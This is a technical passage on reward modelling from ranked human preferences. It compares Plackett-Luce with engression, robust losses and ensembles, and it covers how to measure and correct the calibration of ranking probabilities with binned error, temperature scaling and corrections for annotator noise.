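Shen and colleagues compared engression with Plackett-Luce on simulated rankings of four items in two settings, repeating each 50 times. The true scores were nonlinear functions of five features, but the Plackett-Luce baseline used linear scores. Errors were independent in the first setting. In the second, two nearly equal items had the same error 80% of the time, so the slightly better one won 91% of comparisons instead of 53%.

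| Training rankings | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Plackett-Luce better | Plackett-Luce far from the truth |
| 2,000 | Close, with Plackett-Luce ahead on total-variation distance | Engression better on all four measures |
| 10,000 | Engression better on all four measures | Engression better on all four measures |

The measures were total-variation distance from the true distribution, held-out log loss, error in the pairwise probabilities and Kendall's tau. With independent errors, engression eventually did better because the baseline's scores were linear. Plackett-Luce with the right scores would have been exact. With shared errors, no Plackett-Luce model can be exact, because one item beats another 91% of the time, which requires a score gap of about 2.3, but their results against the other items imply a gap of 0.13.

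The simulation ranked the same four items throughout, so the network could learn how their errors were related. With model responses, the network would have to infer that relation from the text of the responses. A developer would also have to estimate choice probabilities by sampling rankings, which is easy for top choices and pairs but impractical for any particular ranking of nine responses.

### A separate scale for each stage

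If annotators become less consistent further down the ranking, the developer can multiply the scores at stage $k$ by a scale $\lambda_k$, as in the earlier diagnostic. Fixing $\lambda_1=1$ sets the unit and leaves $K-2$ extra parameters. The developer can learn these scales together with the network under the full-ranking loss, or keep the trained scores and fit the scales afterwards. Fitting them afterwards is a convex problem, but it cannot correct errors in the scores.

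Fitting ordinary Plackett-Luce to rankings from the tired annotators in the earlier example, whose scale is 0.5 at the second stage, gives worths of about 3.9, 2.0 and 1 instead of 6, 3 and 1, even with unlimited data. The predicted top-choice probabilities are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Learning the scale and scores together recovers the correct values, and the log loss remains strictly proper for ranking probabilities within this family.

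Dropping the lower ranks avoids estimating these scales. In this example, training only on first choices gives the correct scores, but it loses the precision that later choices would add. It also removes the information needed to identify groups, so a developer who suspects both tiredness and divided tastes should keep the lower ranks and model the scale.

### Training against the worst plausible ranking

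Robust training keeps the Plackett-Luce formula but changes the loss. Wu and colleagues assume that an observed ranking may be wrong, and let an adversary move up to a fraction $\rho$ of its probability to other rankings. The loss is the highest expected full-ranking loss the adversary can cause:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(s;\pi)=(1-\rho)\,L(s;\pi)+\rho\max_{\pi'}L(s;\pi')$$

The worst ranking sorts the responses from lowest to highest score. Swapping two adjacent responses changes only the denominator that applies after the first of them is chosen. That denominator is larger, and the ranking less likely, if the higher-scoring response is the one that remains. Computing the maximum therefore takes one sort instead of a search through K! rankings. For the ranking ABC with worths 6, 3 and 1 and $\rho=0.1$, the loss is $0.9\times0.80+0.1\times3.40=1.06$.

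This loss is not proper. With two responses, suppose the true probability of A winning is $p\ge 1/2$. The expected loss is lowest at a predicted probability of

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\,(1-\rho)p\right)$$

With $\rho=0.1$, a true probability of 0.75 becomes 0.675, and any true probability between 0.5 and 0.556 becomes 0.5. In the worked example, the learned top-choice probabilities for the three responses are 0.51, 0.35 and 0.14.

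The robust loss also does not correct the probabilities for mistaken labels. If 80% of annotators prefer A but 10% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins 74% of the labelled comparisons. The ordinary loss recovers 0.74, while the robust loss with $\rho=0.1$ gives 0.67, which is further from 0.80. The benefit of the robust loss is stability. The best score gap for a single comparison is finite because the predicted probability stops at $1-\rho$ instead of approaching 1.

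Wu and colleagues tested robust training on UltraFeedback by damaging the training rankings and measuring Kendall's tau against undamaged rankings. They either swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest grades or moved a lower-ranked response to first place. In the table, "robust" means $\rho=0.05$.

| Training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | Qwen3-0.6B, robust | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, robust |
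|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Close pair swapped in 40% | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Wrong winner in 40% | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong winner in all | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The gains are small except when every training ranking has the wrong winner. Raising $\rho$ to 0.10 made the larger model worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce in all four rows, so $\rho$ needs tuning.

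In tests with four self-generated responses per prompt, robust training raised the larger model's win rate from 23.8% to 28.9% at the best setting. But robust training with only two responses reached 27.7%. These tests show that the loss can improve the order of responses or the quality of generated text. A developer who wants choice probabilities from a robustly trained model should recalibrate it on new human choices.

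### Reducing several scores to one

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response, and best-of-n selection needs a rule for picking one of n samples. Stage scales and robust training still provide one score per response. A mixture gives each response a separate score for each group, so the developer must decide how to combine the scores.

Suppose 55% of annotators have worths 6, 3 and 1 for responses A, B and C, and 45% have worths 1, 3 and 6. A is the most likely top choice overall, with probability 0.375, but B has the highest average score (log worth), 1.10 compared with 0.99 for A. B is also the choice if we pick the response whose lowest group score is highest. Adding 2 to every score in the second group changes that choice to A, even though it changes no ranking probability. Choosing by lowest score therefore requires a common zero point for the groups, which rankings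 do not provide.

Under CRS, a response's score depends on the other responses in the set. For best-of-n selection, the developer can score all n samples together and choose the one most likely to come first. But if training used sets of four and selection uses 64 samples, each score adds up 63 shifts instead of three, which is far outside the training conditions. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to choose a reference set of competitors, and that choice could change which response is favoured.

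With correlated errors, the average score $s_i$ is a natural reward. It orders each pair of responses by majority preference, because the difference between their errors is symmetric. But the response with the highest average score may not have the highest top-choice probability, since near-duplicates can split first choices between them.

Plain Plackett-Luce is therefore a good choice when the application needs one score and a richer model barely improves held-out loss. It can also predict better when data are scarce. In the evenly divided population above, the two-group mixture lowers the expected loss by 0.042 but adds three parameters for three responses. By the $1/(2n)$ approximation, the mixture needs about 36 rankings of the same set to predict better than plain Plackett-Luce. Most preference datasets have only one ranking per set, so any benefit must come from patterns the network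 can learn across prompts.

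## Measuring the calibration of a trained ranking model

A lower held-out loss shows that one model predicts rankings better than another, but not that outcomes it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. For rankings, calibration also depends on which probability the developer checks. Thies and colleagues define calibration separately for full rankings, for the order within a subset of responses and for the top few places, and prove which of these definitions imply the others.

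### Full rankings, sub-rankings and top-k lists

A model is full-rank calibrated if, among all prompts that receive the same predicted distribution $p$, every ranking $\pi$ occurs with its predicted frequency:

$$P(\text{ranking}=\pi \mid \text{prediction}=p)=p(\pi)$$

Sub-k calibration applies the same condition to the order of any k responses. The predicted probability of an order is the sum of the predicted probabilities of all full rankings that put those responses in that order. Pairs are the smallest case, k = 2. Top-k calibration instead sums over the rankings that begin with a given list of k responses, so top-1 calibration concerns which response is ranked first.

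Full-rank calibration implies both of the others. If each ranking occurs as often as predicted among prompts with the same full prediction, then so does any set of rankings, such as those that place one response above another. Prompts that share a pairwise prediction can be divided into groups that share a full prediction. The pairwise frequency matches the prediction in each group, so it also matches across all of them. By the same reasoning, calibration on triples implies calibration on pairs.

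The reverse implications do not hold, and calibration on pairs does not imply calibration on top choices, or vice versa. In the table, the true distribution is uniform for every prompt, and each model's prediction is the same across prompts.

| | Truth | Model right on pairs | Model right on top choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| ACB | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| BAC | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
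| BCA | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| CAB | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| CBA | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A above B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B first | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The first model, the counterexample from the opening section, gets every pair right but gives B half its correct chance of first place. The second gives each response the correct 1/3 chance of first place but gets all three pairs wrong. The only exception is a list of the top K−1 places, which also determines last place and is therefore equivalent to a full ranking.

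A reward model cannot produce either of these predictions, because neither is a Plackett-Luce distribution. But it can make the opposite mistake. A model that gives all three responses equal scores predicts the uniform distribution. If annotators rank as in the "right on pairs" column, this model is calibrated on pairs, yet it gives B a 1/3 chance of first place when the true chance is 1/6.

Few prompts receive exactly the same full prediction, so developers usually test a weaker condition that groups cases by a single probability, which Thies and colleagues call rankwise calibration. Suppose a model predicts top-choice probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the rest. If the second response wins 20% of the time in one half and 40% in the other, its predicted 0.3 is right on average but wrong in both halves. For complete rankings, rankwise calibration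 does not imply calibration on pairs or on top choices, so developers still need to test those separately.

### Binned error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the predicted probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the average prediction $c_b$ in each bin with the frequency $f_b$ of the event:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|f_b-c_b|$$

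Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in the bin and $n$ the total. Sampling noise makes the error positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. With independent cases spread evenly over ten bins, the expected error for such a model is about 0.07 for 200 cases, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. To find the noise level for a particular test set, the developer can repeatedly draw outcomes from the model's own probabilities and recompute the error.

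Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the cases have a prediction of 0.61 and a true frequency of 0.71, and the other half have a prediction of 0.69 and a true frequency of 0.59, the average prediction and average frequency are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the measured calibration error.

The measure is uninformative for long rankings. The average ranking of nine responses has a probability of about 0.000003, so a model can be wrong by a factor of ten on most rankings and still have an error close to zero. Thies and colleagues tried to limit this effect by counting only the most frequent rankings, up to 95% of those observed, but the error for long rankings of movies still stayed near zero. They suggest replacing the absolute difference with a relative measure, such as Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also recommend starting with pairs. An error above 0.1 on pairs already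 rules out calibration on longer rankings, while a small error justifies moving on to triples. Log loss needs no bins, and it rises by 0.69 when the model halves the probability of the ranking that occurs, however small that probability is.

### Results on movies and political parties

Thies and colleagues tested five models on two real datasets. One contains 602 rankings of 15 movies, derived from star ratings. The other contains 170 people's rankings of six German political parties, which the models predicted from survey answers. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data after training on the other four.

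| Model | How it predicts | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | A network outputs one score per item | Generally poor |
| Mallows | Probability falls exponentially with the number of pairs that differ from a reference order | Generally poor |
| Pairwise | A separate decision tree for each pair | Best on pairs |
| Pairwise, converted to Plackett-Luce | Worths fitted to the pairwise probabilities | Poor |
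| Ranking classifier | Each ranking seen in training is a class; the rest share the remaining probability equally | Mixed, with large errors on pairs |

The pairwise probabilities were well calibrated, but converting them to a Plackett-Luce model lost that calibration. The Plackett-Luce formula describes 15 movies with only 14 independent score gaps, which cannot in general reproduce 105 separately learned probabilities.

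The rest of the comparison is harder to interpret. After training, the researchers recalibrated the pairwise model with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to its outputs, but they describe no such step for the Plackett-Luce network. They trained that network, which had about 18,000 weights, for 50 passes over roughly 480 movie rankings, so overfitting may explain part of its poor result. Each political test fold had only 34 people, too few for ten bins.

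The pattern was similar on eight further datasets converted from classification tasks. Plackett-Luce was better calibrated than Mallows but still poorly calibrated on several of the larger item sets. The "true" rankings in these datasets came from sorting a classifier's class probabilities, so they contain no human disagreement for a model to match.

### Reward models on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues also measured top-1 calibration for the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 1,865 cases, or 1,763 without the ties category. Each of those 1,763 cases has one chosen response and three rejected ones. The researchers pooled the predictions for all four responses and used ten equal-width bins.

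Calibration and accuracy were strongly but imperfectly linked. The link was closest for the overall leaderboard score and, among the categories, for safety and for spotting off-topic answers. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality in those two categories varies by degrees, so confidence can track it, whereas one small mistake can ruin an answer in mathematics.

The formula in the paper's appendix computes top-choice probabilities by dividing each reward by the sum of the four rewards. This is correct for worths, but Bradley-Terry training produces scores, which can be negative, so a developer who repeats the test should exponentiate them first. The procedure also does not rescale the scores, so part of each model's error may come from the scale of its scores, which a developer can change without affecting accuracy.

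The benchmark in *RewardBench 2* (2025) designates a best response but does not record how often people would choose each one. Suppose people choose among four responses with frequencies 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on every prompt, and a reward model predicts those frequencies exactly. If the benchmark always designates the most popular response, the model's calibration error is 0.2, even though its predictions match people's choices. A model that gives each response a probability of 0.25 has an error of zero, because exactly one in four is correct. The results show whether a model's confidence matches its chance of picking the designated answer, which is useful for detecting errors but not very useful for measuring human disagreement. *RewardBench 2* presents the benchmark as a test of accuracy and recommends it mainly as a guide for best-of-n sampling.

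### A procedure for human choices

1. Hold out prompts that the model has not trained on, and collect several annotators' judgements of each response set. Use sets of the same size and source as in the application.
2. Divide these prompts into a fitting half and a test half, so that no prompt appears in both.
3. Compute the log loss and the binned error for the probability the application needs. Compare the log loss with that of equal scores.
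4. Fit one temperature on the fitting half, by minimising the log loss on individual judgements.
5. On the test half, compute both measures again, separately for pairs and for top choices. Repeat this for each type of prompt.
6. Resample whole prompts to get the uncertainty, because judgements of the same prompt are not independent.

If the developer always lists the preferred response in a pair first, the first response wins every time, and any predicted probability below 1 that it wins looks too low. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by counting each comparison in both orders, with opposite labels.

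*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a temperature for each model on 11,026 pairs, then measures log loss and the Brier score on 11,535 pairs from other prompts. Even with that many test pairs, the differences between two of its training configurations were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What one temperature can mend

Dividing every score by a temperature $T$ gives the top-choice probabilities

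$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 spreads them apart. If training has doubled all the scores, $T=2$ restores the right probabilities. Fitting $T$ takes little data, since 500 independent pairs with score gaps of about 1 are enough to estimate $1/T$ with a standard error of about 0.1.

The developer should choose $T$ by minimizing a proper loss, not the binned error, because a very large $T$ makes all the probabilities equal and the binned error zero, as in the RewardBench example.

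At the best temperature, the average score of the responses people chose equals the average the model predicts. A single temperature corrects only this average. It cannot change which of two responses scores higher, and it is the same for every prompt. Suppose that at a score gap of 1.1, people choose the higher-scoring response 90% of the time on coding prompts and 60% of the time on creative writing, and the test set has equally many of each. The best temperature is then about 1, and the model predicts 75% for both. The binned error is zero, but the log loss is 0.56 instead of the 0.50 that separate temperatures would give. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns of this dependence on the prompt and adds that a fitted correction goes out of date during reinforcement learning, as the language model's responses change.

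When rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce, pairs and top choices may need different temperatures. In the earlier example, the tired annotators' score gaps halve at the second stage. A reward model with the correct scores needs $T=1$ for top choices. The best temperature for pairs from the same rankings is about 1.25, but it would lower A's top-choice probability from the correct 0.60 to 0.55. The developer can use a separate temperature for each, but the two sets of probabilities then no longer come from one ranking distribution.

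Isotonic regression is more flexible than a single temperature, but it has many more values to estimate. It fits any rising step function from scores to probabilities, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) explains for models that grade partial solutions. Applied to score gaps, it can correct a curve of the wrong shape. But the odds of response A over C then no longer equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so the softmax cannot turn the corrected pairwise probabilities into top-choice probabilities.

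### Errors from having few annotators

Log loss on individual judgements is unbiased even with one annotator per prompt. Several annotators help when the developer wants to compare a prediction with the share of votes on a particular pair, but the vote share is itself noisy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, show that this noise adds a constant to the mean squared difference between predictions and vote shares. For a pair where a share $p$ of the population prefers the first response and $n$ annotators vote, the addition is

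$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Scoring a predicted probability against the vote share of $n$ independent annotators adds $p(1-p)/n$ to the expected squared error, where $p$ is the true choice probability. At $p=0.6$, this addition is 0.06 with four annotators and 0.024 with ten. A prediction that is wrong by ten percentage points has a true squared error of only 0.01, so the added noise can easily be larger than the true error. The addition is the same for every model, so comparisons between models remain fair on average. To estimate the true error, the developer can subtract $v(1-v)/(n-1)$ from the squared error for each pair, where $v$ is the observed vote share and $n$ is at least two.

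Selecting pairs by their votes introduces a different error. If 75% of people prefer A, four annotators will all choose A about 32% of the time. A developer who tests only on unanimous pairs would conclude that the correct prediction of 0.75 is too low. Majority labels have a similar effect. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority of five annotators will choose A 68% of the time, so a temperature fitted to majority labels makes the model overconfident about individual choices. Halpern and colleagues note that preference datasets typically keep only the majority label. When they do, the developer has to recover the original votes or collect new ones.

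### Ensembles that reproduce disagreement

Halpern and colleagues propose to match vote shares with several reward functions instead of one. Each function $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, the weights sum to 1, and the predicted share of people who prefer A to B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

$$\hat p(A\succ B)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A)>r_j(B)]$$

An ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the mean squared difference between its predictions and the true shares of people who prefer one response to the other is at most $\varepsilon$. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because the predictions must be accurate for individual pairs. Predicting 1/2 for every pair would fail unless people were evenly split on all of them.

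Ensembles can match populations that Bradley-Terry cannot. In the earlier colour example, an ensemble with one function for each group, weighted 0.4 and 0.6, reproduces all three pairwise probabilities exactly.

Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions are enough for any population, provided that each annotator's preferences can be expressed by a reward function. They draw $k$ annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. For any pair, the share of the $k$ who prefer A has variance $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The squared error averaged over random draws is therefore also at most $1/(4k)$, and at least one draw must do as well as the average. A typical error of ten percentage points corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.01$, for which 25 functions are enough.

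The theorem guarantees that a small ensemble exists but doesn't show how to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares. Halpern and colleagues therefore train the reward models one at a time. They fit each new model to the error left by the earlier ones, then adjust all the weights to minimise the training error.

They also prove that a developer loses little accuracy by removing functions that disagree unusually often with the population. But the bound is weak at realistic errors. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, limiting the removed weight to 10% sets the threshold for "unusually often" above 120% disagreement, which no function can reach.

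In experiments with ensembles of up to eight Llama-3-8B reward models, two to four models were often enough to beat the best single deterministic function, which always predicts that everyone sides with the majority. The gains tapered off at around six. For a pair with majority share $p$, the deterministic function has a squared error of $(1-p)^2$, while a constant prediction of 1/2 has an error of $(p-1/2)^2$. The first error exceeds the second by $3/4-p$, so the datasets' average majority shares indicate how hard the deterministic function was to beat.

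| Dataset | Votes per pair | Average majority share | Error of the single function minus error of predicting 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 people | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 people | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 people | 84% | −0.09 |

If the held-out prompts have similar majority shares, predicting 1/2 for every pair would beat the single function on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. An ensemble of two equally weighted functions that always disagree can make that prediction. Beating the single function is better evidence on the other two datasets, but the votes in PersonalLLM come from reward models, and Reddit TL;DR has only 3,217 pairs. The comparison also leaves out a single reward model with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which can represent any degree of disagreement on a pair.

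A model can match every pairwise probability and still get the top-choice probabilities wrong. If all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common, an equal mix of two functions, one ranking them ABC and the other CBA, gives the correct probability of one half for every pair. But it never puts B first, although B is first in a third of the rankings. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover top choices in larger sets from pairwise data alone, and that annotators would have to rank the set or pick its best response.
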